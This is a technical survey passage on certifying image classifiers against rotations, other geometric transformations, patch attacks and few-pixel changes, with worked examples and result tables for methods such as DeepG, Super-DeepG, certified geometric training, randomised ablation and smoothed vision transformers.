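Rotating an image takes several operations per pixel, including computing the sine and cosine of the angle and the weights for bilinear interpolation. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, introduced Semantify-NN, a verifier that writes these operations as extra layers in front of the network. The combined network takes only the angle as input, so its perturbation set is an interval, which is a one-dimensional L-infinity ball that existing norm-ball verifiers can process. For the colour, lighting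 and rotation attacks they studied, this method certified ranges two to three orders of magnitude larger than enclosing the altered images in a norm ball did. Splitting the input range increased the certified ranges by a further 100% to 300%.

This approach gives loose bounds because it bounds each operation separately, ignoring what the operations have in common. For the pixel at (13, 0) and angles between 28° and 30°, the source point's horizontal coordinate lies between 11.26 and 11.48, and its vertical coordinate between −6.5 and −6.10. If the four original pixels around that point are all white, the rotated pixel is white at every angle in the range, because the four weights always add up to 1. But interval arithmetic bounds each weight separately, so it also allows all four to be at their smallest together. The resulting interval for the pixel runs from 0.47 to 1.70. Clipping it to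 valid values still leaves [0.47, 1], although the true value is always 1.

Narrower pieces reduce this error. For angles between 29.75° and 30°, the same calculation gives a lower limit of 0.92. The Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV), from *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, bounds each operation with intervals and then uses IBP for the network. This is fast enough that FGV can use a very large number of pieces.

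Much of FGV's speed comes from reusing the interpolation weights, which depend on the angle and the size of the image but not on its content. FGV computes the weights once for each piece of the range and uses them for every image in the batch. More than 99% of the possible weights are usually zero, so it stores and multiplies only the nonzero ones. For a batch of 256 MNIST images, FGV computed the pixel intervals in 0.0029 seconds, compared with 33.10 seconds for Semantify-NN. Only FGV used a graphics processor in that comparison, but it was still over a hundred times faster on an ordinary processor, processing one image at a time.

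Replacing the intervals with linear bounds helps, but not enough. Balunović and colleagues derived linear bounds for the additions and multiplications in a geometric transformation and compared three ways of describing the pixels under translation, scaling and shearing (slanting the image). The last column gives the results of their own method, DeepG, which bounds the whole transformation at once.

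| Transformation | Intervals, per operation | Linear bounds, per operation | DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation by up to 0.25 pixels | 0% | 14% | 90% |
| Scaling by up to 4% | 0% | 23% | 75% |
| Shearing by up to 10% | 0% | 12% | 38% |

Both right-hand columns use linear bounds, so the difference between them comes from treating the operations separately. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) makes a similar criticism of Semantify-NN, describing its bounds as often "loose or uninformative".

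### DeepG

DeepG treats a rotated pixel's value as a single function of the angle, so it doesn't have to bound intermediate results. For each pixel and each piece of the angle range, it looks for one straight line below the function and another above it. The function is easy to evaluate at any single angle but hard to bound over all of them, so DeepG first finds each line from sampled angles and then corrects it so that the bound holds across the whole piece.

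#### Sampling and fitting

Balunović and colleagues demonstrate the method on one pixel of an MNIST digit, for angles φ from 0 to π/4 radians (45°). They evaluate the pixel at five angles.

| φ (radians) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |

DeepG then looks for the line wφ + b that stays at or below all five values and has the smallest average distance from them. The objective and the constraints are linear in w and b, so this is a linear program, which a standard solver can solve exactly. Here the answer is

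1.07 − 0.9φ,

which passes through the samples at 0.1 and 0.7.

This line is not yet a valid lower bound. At φ = 0 it equals 1.07, but no pixel can be brighter than 1, so the line is too high by at least 0.07. DeepG has to find the largest such error over the whole piece, including the angles between the samples.

#### Bounding the error between samples

Let the residual be the pixel's value minus the line. The line is a valid lower bound if the residual is never negative. DeepG computes a Lipschitz constant L, which is a limit on how steeply the residual can rise or fall. If the residual equals r at the middle of a sub-interval of width h, then nowhere in that sub-interval can it be less than

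r − Lh/2.

For example, if r = 0.05, h = 0.02 and L = 3, the residual is at least 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02 throughout the sub-interval.

To find L, DeepG applies interval arithmetic to the derivative of the pixel's value. This can overestimate the slope, but L is multiplied by the width of the sub-interval, so the overestimate has less effect when the sub-interval is narrow. DeepG repeatedly splits the sub-interval with the worst bound until the bound on the largest error is within a chosen tolerance of the true value. This is a form of branch and bound that splits the range of angles instead of the network.

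#### Shifting the line

In the example, the tolerance is 0.02 and the search returns 0.08, which means that the line is too high by at most 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10. DeepG lowers it by this amount and obtains

0.97 − 0.9φ,

which lies below the pixel's value at every angle from 0 to π/4. It finds the upper line in the same way, except that it shifts that line upwards.

Balunović and colleagues prove that, with enough samples, the average gap between the line and the pixel's value comes as close as desired to the smallest possible gap plus the tolerance. In practice a few samples are enough. In a test that combined rotations of up to 2° with scaling of up to 5%, the method certified 96.5% of the images with 100 samples and a tolerance of 0.01, and took 1.2 seconds. With 10,000 samples and a much smaller tolerance, it certified only slightly more, 98.2%, and took 46.1 seconds.

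### From pixel lines to a certificate

The two lines also solve the concretisation problem for rotation. Linear bound propagation through the network produces a lower bound on the margin of the form a₁x′₁ + … + aₙx′ₙ + c. The verifier replaces each pixel with a positive coefficient by its lower line, and each pixel with a negative coefficient by its upper line. The bound then depends only on the angle and has the form αθ + β. A straight line has its minimum at one end of the interval, so the verifier only has to check the two ends.

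Bounding each pixel between two lines in the rotation angle θ keeps much of the information that separate intervals discard. Suppose θ runs from 0 to 0.5 radians, one pixel lies between θ + 0.2 and θ + 0.3, another lies between θ and θ + 0.1, and the margin is the first pixel minus the second. With separate intervals, the first pixel can be as low as 0.2 and the second as high as 0.6, so the lower bound on the margin is −0.4. With the lines, θ cancels and the lower bound is (θ + 0.2) − (θ + 0.1) = 0.1. This is positive, so the network is robust for every angle in this range.

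Linear pixel bounds also helped on a much larger network. Balunović and colleagues tested rotations of up to 2° on a CIFAR-10 network with 312,000 neurons that they had trained against PGD. They certified 91.1% of the correctly classified images with DeepG's linear bounds and 1.3% with intervals. Computing the linear bounds took about 25 seconds and verifying the network took 528 seconds per image, so the bounds no longer took up most of the running time.

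### Piecewise-linear bounds

A single line fits badly when the curve of the pixel's value bends sharply. In DeepG's example, the pixel stays bright until about 0.4 radians and then darkens quickly. The best upper line for the five samples is 1.02 − 0.25φ, which allows a value of about 0.85 at φ = 0.7, where the pixel's actual value is only 0.44.

Batten and colleagues use several lines for each bound. They divide the piece into parts and fit one line to each part, but every line must bound the samples in all the parts. The upper bound at any angle is the lowest of the upper lines, and the lower bound is the highest of the lower lines. With two parts, the samples in the example give the upper lines 0.99 − 0.1φ and 1.665 − 1.75φ. At φ = 0.7, the lower of the two equals the pixel's value, 0.44. As in DeepG, a Lipschitz search then shifts the bound until it holds at every angle.

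The lower bound in this example does not improve, however, because fitting two lower lines to these samples gives 1.07 − 0.9φ both times. The upper bound is the lowest of its lines, so it can follow a curve that bends downwards, but the lower bound is the highest of its lines and can only bend upwards. More generally, the region between the bounds is always convex, so even with many lines it can only approach the convex hull of the pixel's curve, which contains a lot of empty space if the curve has many bends.

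Batten and colleagues pass these bounds to VENUS, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. On the MNIST network from the DeepG study, with rotations of up to 30° in pieces of 6°, they certified 91 of 98 correctly classified images (92.9%), compared with 86 (87.8%) for DeepG. With one line per bound, VENUS certified 89 (90.8%), partly because it also enforces the limits of 0 and 1 on each pixel. The verifier therefore accounts for three of the five additional images, and the extra lines account for two.

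The extra lines help more when one piece has to cover the whole range. In a test on 50 images with a convolutional MNIST network, rotations of up to 10° and no splitting, they raised the share of verified images from 20% to 48%. Batten and colleagues consider the unsplit case more important because splitting requires a separate run of a computationally intensive verifier for each piece.

Tighter pixel bounds also prevent false counterexamples. In another test without splitting, on a small fully connected network and rotations of up to 5°, VENUS verified 26% of the images with single-line bounds and reported counterexamples for the other 74%. With piecewise bounds, it verified 28%. At least one of the earlier counterexamples must therefore have been an image that satisfies the single-line bounds but that no rotation can produce. VENUS is complete only for the set of images that the bounds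 allow, which is larger than the set of rotated images.

Durand and colleagues later made the method up to 89% faster and its bounds up to 7% tighter, and also extended it to camera motion.

### Super-DeepG

In Super-DeepG (2026), Cohen and colleagues instead kept one line per bound and made the calculation fast enough to use many narrow pieces. DeepG runs a linear-programming solver for every pixel and then an iterative search whose length is hard to predict. Neither suits a graphics processor, which is fastest when it performs the same fixed calculation on many numbers at once.

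The solver is unnecessary because the best lower line always touches at least one sample. If it touched none, moving it up slightly would reduce its average distance from the samples while keeping it below them all. Super-DeepG therefore considers lines through each sample in turn, which leaves only the slope to choose. Every other sample limits the slope from above or below, and the best permitted slope is one of these limits.

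In DeepG's example, a line through the sample at 0.1 must not rise above the other four samples, which limits its slope to at most −0.1, −0.2, −0.475 and −0.9. The strictest limit, −0.9, gives the line 1.07 − 0.9φ, which the linear program also found. No line through the sample at 0.2 works, because its slope would have to be at least −0.1 to stay below the sample at 0.1 and at most −1.06 to stay below the one at 0.7. With ten samples there are only ten such cases per pixel, and a graphics processor can handle all the pixels together.

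Super-DeepG also replaces the iterative search with a single pass. It divides the piece into N equal sub-intervals, applies the Lipschitz bound at the middle of each one and takes the worst result. To match DeepG's tolerance ε on a piece of width h, it needs

N ≥ Lh/(2ε).

For pieces of 1° on MNIST, where the largest slope limit was 29 and the tolerance 0.001, about 250 sub-intervals are enough.

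#### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Cohen and colleagues tested both methods on the convolutional networks from the original DeepG study, using the first 100 test images of each dataset. The networks correctly classified 98 of the MNIST images and 74 of the CIFAR-10 images. Balunović and colleagues had trained both networks on rotated images and against PGD, but not with a verifier. The table includes the published result of Batten and colleagues for comparison. All percentages are certified accuracies, so misclassified images count as failures.

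| Dataset and range | Width of each piece | Method | Certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±30° | 1° | DeepG | 98% | 210.72 |
| MNIST, ±30° | 1° | Super-DeepG | 98% | 0.40 |
| MNIST, ±30° | 6° | DeepG | 86% | 48.38 |
| MNIST, ±30° | 6° | Super-DeepG | 86% | 1.14 |
| MNIST, ±30° | 6° | Piecewise-linear | 91% | 28.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | 1° | DeepG | 65% | 2,389.70 |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | 1° | Super-DeepG | 65% | 7.58 |

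With pieces of 1°, both methods certified every MNIST image that the network classified correctly. With pieces of 6°, they failed to certify twelve of these images for the same network and attack. The piecewise-linear method certified five of the twelve, but narrower pieces allowed all twelve to be certified in much less time. Narrower pieces help because a series of small convex regions can follow the bends in a pixel's curve, while a wide piece needs one convex region that encloses the whole curve over that piece.

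Super-DeepG certified the same number of images with 10 samples per pixel as with 1,000. With 10 samples, it took 0.13 seconds on MNIST with pieces of 6° and 1.90 seconds on CIFAR-10. The 0.40-second result in the table also uses 10 samples.

The speed-ups partly reflect the hardware. Super-DeepG ran on a graphics processor, while DeepG, which cannot use one, ran on a 20-core processor. Cohen and colleagues also note that DeepG was slower on their machine than in the original study. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* reports 78.18 seconds per image for DeepG on the same CIFAR-10 task, with the same 65% certified. Compared with that time, Super-DeepG is about 10 times faster instead of 315 times, or about 40 times faster with ten samples.

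A better verifier could hardly raise the 65% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, so a substantial improvement would require a more robust network. Balunović and colleagues tried 100 random rotations of each of the 74 correctly classified images and fooled this network on 8 of them (10.8%). They certified 65 (87.8%), which leaves only one undecided.

### Training for interval bounds

Certified Geometric Training (CGT), from *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, uses FGV during training to produce networks on which interval bounds work well. Computing the loss over every piece of the range would take too long, so CGT draws one random angle θ for each batch of images and uses a small interval around it. The loss is

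κ × (loss at θ) + (1 − κ) × (loss from the worst scores over [θ − ν, θ + ν]).

IBP computes the worst-case scores, as in training for the L-infinity ball. The weight κ starts at 1 and falls to 0.5, while ν grows from 0 to its final value. Over many batches, the random angles cover the full range, so the network gradually learns tight bounds everywhere.

The next table compares four ways of training the CIFAR-10 network against rotations of up to 10°. FGV verified all four networks on the full test set of 10,000 images.

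| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated images only | 83.7% | 0.04% |
| Rotated images and PGD | 76.7% | 38.8% |
| Rotated images and IBP on L-infinity balls | 62.2% | 46.4% |
| CGT | 80.5% | 63.2% |

CGT gave the highest certified accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by only about three percentage points compared with ordinary training on rotated images. Training on L-infinity balls lowered it by more than 21 points. One likely reason is that the L-infinity balls gave every pixel an interval about 0.016 wide, whereas CGT's intervals were less than 0.0003 wide on average and so constrained the network much less. Such narrow intervals are enough because FGV can check so many small pieces of the rotation range. On CIFAR-10, each piece is 0.0002° wide, and FGV checked all 100,000 pieces for an image in about half a second.

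On MNIST, CGT reached 94.2% certified accuracy against rotations of up to 30° and 99.1% clean accuracy. The pieces were 0.25° wide, and FGV took 0.00045 seconds per image.

#### Why FGV stalls on other networks

FGV does much worse on networks that were not trained for it. Cohen and colleagues ran FGV on DeepG's CIFAR-10 network, where Super-DeepG certifies 65% of the first 100 images.

| Width of each piece | Certified by FGV | Seconds per image |
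|---|---|---|
| 0.002° | 6% | 0.57 |
| 0.0002° | 19% | 5.39 |
| 0.00002° | 23% | 44.40 |
| 0.000002° | 23% | 443.00 |

The main problem is that IBP's errors build up from layer to layer, so even tiny input intervals become wide by the last layer of an ordinary network. CGT trains the network's weights to limit this growth, and Super-DeepG avoids much of it by propagating linear bounds.

FGV needs such narrow pieces because its bounds are loose, but that doesn't explain why it stops improving. In exact arithmetic, the intervals shrink towards the true scores as the pieces shrink, so FGV should eventually certify every robust image. Rounding error or some detail of the implementation probably sets the limit. FGV also stalled on DeepG's MNIST network, at 70%, and using pieces ten times narrower didn't help.

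#### Is special training still worthwhile?

Super-DeepG's results weaken CGT's evidence that training a network for a fast, loose verifier is more effective than applying a precise verifier to a network trained another way. FGV on the CGT network and Super-DeepG on DeepG's network each certified 65% of the first 100 CIFAR-10 images. On MNIST, Super-DeepG certified 98% of the first 100 images, while CGT's 94.2% is for the full test set.

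CGT's CIFAR-10 network still has a higher clean accuracy, at 80.5% compared with 71.2% for DeepG's. CGT's networks are also faster to verify. On the same graphics processor, FGV took 0.0020 seconds per image on CGT's MNIST network, while Super-DeepG took 0.40 seconds on DeepG's. On CIFAR-10, the times were 1.04 and 1.90 seconds.

The share of images that a precise verifier can certify also depends on how the network was trained, even when the verifier is not used in training. Balunović and colleagues used DeepG to verify several MNIST networks against translations of up to two pixels. They certified 12.0% of the correctly classified images after ordinary training, 20.2% after PGD training and 46.5% after training on translated images. Combining translated images with PGD raised this to 77.0%. They suggest that PGD helps because a verifier's loose pixel bounds act like noise, and PGD makes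 the network less sensitive to noise.

### Reusing proofs across pieces

Verifying one image against either rotations or patches requires many similar proofs. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2022) reduces this work by using one proof in place of many. This works because two perturbation sets that differ considerably at the input can still produce overlapping sets of neuron values a few layers later.

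If a neuron is connected to all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by weights of size 0.01, a 2 × 2 patch can change its value by at most 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. An L-infinity attack with ε = 0.1 can change it by up to 784 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.784. The patch's interval for this neuron therefore lies well inside the L-infinity ball's interval, even though patched images can lie outside the ball, since a patch can turn a black pixel white. If this holds for every neuron in a layer, a proof for the ball from that layer onwards also covers the patch.

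The verifier first searches for the largest L-infinity ball around the image that it can certify. It computes the ball's bounds at an early layer, encloses them in a box, and shrinks the box if necessary until it can prove that every point in it leads to the correct class. This box is the template. For each patch position, the verifier then computes bounds only up to the template's layer and checks whether they lie inside the template. If they do, that position is certified. Otherwise, the verifier continues through the remaining layers as usual, so the shortcut never causes it to lose a certificate.

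Templates at later layers match more often, but each match saves less work. Fischer and colleagues tried a single template layer in a seven-layer MNIST network and got the largest speed-up, 1.83 times, by placing it at the second layer. When they placed templates at both the second and third layers, 94.1% of the 729 patch positions on MNIST matched a template on average, and the time per image fell from 2.14 to about 1.10 seconds. On a CIFAR-10 network of the same design, only 33.7% of positions matched. Across all the networks they tested, verification became 1.2 to 2 times faster. These networks were fully connected. In a convolutional network, a change spreads more slowly through the layers, so matches would appear later and save less time.

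Templates for rotation need a small modification. All the patch sets contain the original image, because the attacker can leave it unchanged at any patch position, but a piece of the rotation range such as 20° to 21° does not contain it. Fischer and colleagues therefore build the templates from L-infinity balls around rotated copies of the image, spaced evenly over the range.

One experiment combined rotation by up to 2° with contrast changes of up to 10% and brightness changes of up to 1%. With the coarsest split, the verifier certified 73% of the MNIST images, and templates reduced the time from 3.06 to 1.87 seconds. With the finest split, it certified 95%, and templates reduced the time from 38.50 to 13.38 seconds. The saving grows with the number of pieces because the verifier builds the template only once.

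### Why every piece must pass

In a harder test, Fischer and colleagues divided rotations of up to 40° into 200 pieces of 0.4° each. The verifier proved 82.1% of the pieces on 100 MNIST images but certified only 15% of the images, because certifying an image requires proving every piece.

A certificate for ±40° guarantees that no angle in that range can change the classifier's answer. It requires a proof for each of the 200 pieces of the range, because an unproven piece might contain an angle that changes the answer, and an attacker needs only one. In this test, the 85 images that failed had proofs for about 158 of the 200 pieces on average.

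If each piece had an independent 82.1% chance of passing, practically no image would have passed all 200. The figure of 15% is much higher because some images are easy to verify at every angle, while others fail over long stretches of the range. Many of these failures may be real misclassifications, since the network was trained to resist patches, not rotations.

A failed piece does not prove that an attack exists, so the verifier can divide it further and try again. The proofs for the pieces that passed still hold. If every piece between −12° and 12° passes, for example, the image is certified for rotations of up to 12°, even if pieces at larger angles fail.

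## Voting and masking classifiers for patches and few-pixel changes

Unlike direct verification and interval training, a voting classifier does not need bounds on a network's neurons. Its base network labels many copies of the image, each with most of the pixels missing, and the classifier outputs the most common label. An attacker can therefore change only the votes of copies that contain altered pixels.

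Suppose 100 copies vote, 75 for class A and 25 for class B, and no permitted attack can affect more than 20 copies. In the worst case, all 20 switch from A to B, and A still wins by 55 to 45. Researchers call this construction a smoothed classifier. It works well only if the base network can classify incomplete images.

### Randomised ablation

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, built a smoothed classifier for the L0 ball. Each copy of the image keeps k randomly chosen pixels and blanks the rest. A blank pixel has to differ from a black one, because black is a real pixel value. They therefore gave the network two numbers for each greyscale pixel, its value v and 1 − v, and used (0, 0) for a blank, which no real pixel can produce.

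The certificate depends on how likely a copy is to contain an altered pixel. An image with N pixels has C(N, k) possible copies. If the attacker alters t pixels, C(N − t, k) of the copies contain none of them. The probability that a random copy contains at least one is therefore

Δ = 1 − C(N − t, k)/C(N, k).

The other copies are identical for the original and the attacked image, so the base network classifies them the same way. The attack can therefore change any class's share of the votes by at most Δ. If the winning class has a share above 0.5 + Δ, it keeps more than half of the votes and still wins.

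For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, 45 of them kept and 8 altered, the probability that a copy avoids every altered pixel is

(739/784) × (738/783) × … × (732/777) ≈ 0.62.

Δ is about 0.38, so the winning class needs a share of the vote above about 0.88. With 12 altered pixels, Δ exceeds 0.5 and even a unanimous vote would not be enough, so under this rule a classifier that keeps 45 pixels can never certify more than 11 altered pixels.

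### Certificates from sampled votes

There are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to keep 45 of 784 pixels, too many to count every vote, so Levine and Feizi estimated the result from a random sample. They used 1,000 copies to pick the leading class and another 10,000 to compute a lower limit, with 95% confidence, on its true share of the votes. To certify eight pixels, the class needs roughly 8,840 of the 10,000 votes, which is slightly more than the required true share to allow for sampling error.

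An image that does not qualify still has up to a 5% chance of receiving such a certificate, because the sample may be unusually favourable. A larger sample can reduce this risk or tighten the estimate, but it cannot remove the risk, so the certificate is weaker than one from a sound verifier. The certificate also describes the winner of the full vote, whereas the deployed classifier estimates that winner from a sample each time and abstains if the vote is too close.

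The table shows the effect of keeping more pixels. The median certificate is the largest number of altered pixels at which certified accuracy is at least 50%.

| Dataset | Pixels kept | Clean accuracy | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 | 32.32% | none |
| MNIST | 20 | 90.29% | 3 pixels |
| MNIST | 45 | 96.72% | 8 pixels |
| MNIST | 100 | 98.75% | 4 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 68.41% | 6 pixels |
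| CIFAR-10 | 75 | 78.25% | 7 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 85.22% | 4 pixels |

Keeping more pixels makes the base network more accurate but also makes each copy more likely to contain an altered pixel. With 100 pixels kept on MNIST, an attack on eight pixels affects about 67% of the copies, which is too many for the majority rule to certify the prediction.

On CIFAR-10, an unprotected network of the same design has a clean accuracy of 93.02%. The base network also overfits badly. With 75 pixels kept, it correctly classified 99.33% of the copies of training images but only 74.08% of the copies of test images, even though training almost never used the same copy twice.

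Blanking the removed pixels works better than replacing them with random values. Lee and colleagues used random values in a method from the same year, so the network could not tell which pixels were genuine. The method's median certificate on MNIST was 4 pixels, compared with 8 for blanking.

The true robustness may be much higher than the certified robustness. Levine and Feizi used 275 test images to attack the MNIST classifier that keeps 45 pixels. The attack had to change a median of 31 pixels to succeed, compared with 9 for an ordinary network and 22 for the strongest earlier defence. A better attack might need to change fewer pixels.

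### A tighter bound from the runner-up

The majority rule assumes that a single rival gets every vote the winner does not. If several classes share those votes, comparing the winner with the runner-up certifies more images. The attack can lower the winner's share by at most Δ and raise the runner-up's by at most Δ, so the winner is safe if its lead exceeds 2Δ. For 45 kept pixels and 8 altered ones, the lead must exceed about 75.6 percentage points. A winner with 80% of the votes passes this test if the runner-up has 4%, but it fails the majority rule, which requires 88%.

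Levine and Feizi also derived this condition but used the majority rule in their experiments. Jia, Wang and colleagues refined the condition in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). Each class's share is a whole number of copies divided by C(N, k), so they rounded the estimated lower limit up to the next possible value and the upper limits down. They also proved that, for a single predicted class, no method can certify more pixels from the same limits on the vote shares without further assumptions about the base network.

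The rounding has almost no effect at this scale, because it changes a share by less than 10⁻⁷³. In later tests in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023), Jia and colleagues' version still had larger median certificates, with 10 pixels instead of 8 on MNIST and 10 instead of 7 on CIFAR-10. The likely reasons are the runner-up condition, larger samples of up to 100,000 copies, and different numbers of kept pixels. The best settings kept 25 pixels on MNIST and 15 on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy of 93.1% and 64.7% respectively.

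### Feature partition aggregation

Hammoudeh and Lowd removed the randomness with feature partition aggregation, which divides the pixels among many small networks. Each pixel belongs to exactly one network during both training and prediction, so changing one pixel can change at most one vote.

One changed vote can reduce the winner's lead by two, because the winner loses a vote and the runner-up gains one. A lead of 2t votes is therefore enough to protect against t altered pixels, but the lead must be 2t + 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up. For 25 pixels, a lead of 51 votes is always enough. The certificate holds with certainty because the method doesn't use sampling.

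Spreading each network's pixels across the image helps because neighbouring pixels tend to carry similar information. With 180 networks, Hammoudeh and Lowd gave the first network pixels 1, 181, 361 and so on, and the second pixels 2, 182, 362 and so on. Compared with random sets, such regular spacing raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11.9 points on MNIST.

They also replaced the simple vote with a run-off. The two classes with the most votes advance to a second round, where each network votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. This uses the networks that had voted for a third class. To change the result, the attacker must either push the winner out of the top two or bring in a rival that beats it in the second round. The certificate uses whichever route requires fewer changed votes.

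With the run-off, the median certificate was 12 pixels on MNIST, at 87.2% clean accuracy, and 13 pixels on CIFAR-10, at 62.4%. With fewer networks, the median certificate was 10 pixels and clean accuracy was 96.1% on MNIST and 75.0% on CIFAR-10, well above that of randomised ablation at the same median.

For the largest attacks, Hammoudeh and Lowd used 180 networks on CIFAR-10, so each network received only five or six of the 1,024 pixels. They certified 41.0% of the test images against changes to any 25 pixels. This guarantee covers every 5 × 5 patch, and also several smaller patches with 25 pixels in total. With a simple vote instead of a run-off, they certified 37.8%. Randomised ablation certified 28.2% at 25 pixels under the original rule and 36.4% with Jia and colleagues' bound.

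The guarantee also covers changes to the training data. An attacker who alters the same 25 pixel positions in every training image and in the test image can affect at most 25 networks. Randomised ablation lacks this protection because its single base network trains on all pixel positions.

Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 7.3 milliseconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for Jia and colleagues' version of randomised ablation. Training was about ten times slower on a single machine, although the networks are independent and can train in parallel.

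### Box-NN

*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) replaces the vote with a distance suited to L0 changes. Its classifier, Box-NN, stores boxes, each with a class label. The distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels whose values fall outside the box's intervals, and the classifier outputs the label of the nearest box.

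Changing one pixel changes the distance to any box by at most one. Suppose an image is 40 pixels away from the nearest box labelled "3" and 67 away from the nearest box with any other label. After 13 pixels change, the distance to the nearest "3" box is at most 53 and the distance to every other label's boxes is at least 54, so the answer is still "3". In general, the answer cannot change if the number of altered pixels is less than half the difference between the two distances.

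Box-NN starts with small boxes around randomly chosen training images, and training moves their sides to increase this difference. Counting pixels gives no useful gradient, because moving a side slightly usually leaves the count unchanged. Pal and colleagues therefore trained on how far each pixel's value lies outside its interval, and used the exact count for certification.

The median certificate on MNIST was 13 pixels, one more than for feature partition aggregation with a run-off. But some settings of the voting methods had higher certified accuracy when few pixels were altered. Pal and colleagues tested only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and report that suitable boxes are harder to learn on more complex datasets. A cat or a truck can appear in many positions and colours, so a few boxes with independent limits on each pixel describe either class poorly.

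Box-NN's design is based on a theorem about the data. If a robust classifier exists for attacks on t of N pixels, at least one class must have most of its images in a region whose volume is no more than a constant times exp(−t²/N). This hardly restricts the volume for the attacks that Box-NN certifies. For t = 13 and N = 784, the exponential is about 0.81. The certificates do not depend on the theorem, because they follow directly from the distances.

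### Counting the votes that a patch can reach

A certificate for any 25 pixels is stronger than necessary against a 5 × 5 patch, whose pixels form a single block. In 2020, Levine and Feizi used this structure in a method called derandomised smoothing. Each copy of the image keeps one vertical band and blanks out the rest. There are few enough bands to run the base network on all of them, so the method needs no sampling.

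A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide. Bands that run past the right edge continue at the left, so there are 32 possible bands of each width. Suppose each band is 4 pixels wide and the patch occupies columns 10 to 14. The eight bands that start at columns 7 to 14 touch the patch. In general, a patch n pixels wide touches n + s − 1 bands of width s.

The attacker can therefore change at most 8 of the 32 votes. The winner can lose 8 votes and the runner-up can gain 8, so a lead of more than 16 guarantees the result. A lead of exactly 16 is enough if the tie rule favours the winner. For example, if "truck" has 22 votes and "car" has 5, an attack can at worst narrow the result to 14 to 13.

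A patch appears in far fewer copies when each copy keeps adjacent pixels. A band of width 4 contains 128 pixels, and a 5 × 5 patch touches 25% of the bands. If each copy kept 128 pixels scattered at random, about 97% of the copies would contain part of the patch. Levine and Feizi also tried square blocks in place of bands. There are as many blocks as pixels in the image, and an n × n patch touches (n + s − 1)² blocks of side s. Bands certified more images than blocks on both datasets, although the difference on CIFAR-10 was small.

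On CIFAR-10, the voting classifier reached 57.58% certified accuracy against 5 × 5 patches, with 83.82% clean accuracy. Chiang and colleagues' best network had reached only 30.3% certified accuracy and took 15.4 hours to train on one graphics processor, compared with about 2.5 hours for the voting classifier.

Voting did less well on MNIST, with 52.44% certified accuracy and 96.54% clean accuracy, compared with 60.4% and 92.0% for interval training. A narrow band of a digit image often shows only black background, so Levine and Feizi let the base network abstain when no class scored high enough. In their validation tests, this raised certified accuracy on MNIST from 22.20% to 53.22%, but it had little effect on CIFAR-10, where every band shows part of a photograph.

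When they sampled the bands at random and allowed for the resulting uncertainty, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50.38%. Counting every vote exactly, with no abstentions, raised it to 57.36%.

Vertical bands protect poorly against wide patches. A horizontal line of 24 pixels touches 27 of the 32 bands, so no voting lead can be large enough to certify the prediction, while a vertical line of the same length touches only four. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's CIFAR-10 comparison on 24-pixel rectangles, the certified accuracy of column voting ranged from 0% to 72.7%, depending on the rectangle's shape. Feature partition aggregation had a certified accuracy of 41.6% for every shape.

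### Vision transformers as base networks

The counting rule works with any base network, so a better network improves the results without changing the proof. In *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021), Salman, Jain and colleagues replaced the usual convolutional network with a vision transformer, which cuts an image into small squares and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. All the tokens can exchange information at every layer. A convolutional network combines only neighbouring pixels at first, so it processes many blank pixels before it can relate distant parts of the image.

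The table gives their CIFAR-10 results with bands of width 4. ViT-S and ViT-B are a small and a larger vision transformer.

| Base network | Clean | Certified, 2 × 2 patch | Certified, larger patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and Feizi's network | 83.9% | 68.9% | 56.2% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 86.4% | 71.6% | 59.0% |
| ViT-S | 88.4% | 75.0% | 63.8% |
| ViT-B | 90.8% | 78.1% | 67.6% |

The size of the larger patch is uncertain. Salman and colleagues label it 4 × 4, which is 1.6% of a CIFAR-10 image, but their figures for three earlier methods are identical to those *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists for patches covering 2.4% of the image, which corresponds to 5 × 5. The comparison between networks is still informative, provided all the figures in the column refer to the same patch.

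A transformer can also skip the blank parts of a copy by dropping their tokens. On 1,024 ImageNet photographs, the smoothed ViT-B took 31.5 seconds, while a convolutional network of similar size took 694.5 seconds. A ViT-B without voting took 0.95 seconds. Salman and colleagues reduced the smoothed ViT-B's time to 3.2 seconds by using only every tenth band, which lowered certified accuracy for patches covering 2% of the photograph from 38.3% to 36.9%.

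### Networks with small receptive fields

A neuron's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. In some networks, each position in the last layer has a small receptive field and produces its own class scores, which the network combines into an answer. If the receptive fields are r pixels wide, an n × n patch can affect at most (n + r − 1)² of these positions. Voting with square blocks gives the same count, but here one run of the network produces all the local scores.

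The patch could still produce very large scores at a few positions and outweigh all the others. To prevent this, PatchGuard, a defence by Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, masks the region with the strongest evidence for a class before adding up the scores. The mask must be at least as large as the patch. Salman and colleagues point out that PatchGuard's best published results use a separate model for each patch size, and that each model certifies nothing against patches larger than that size.

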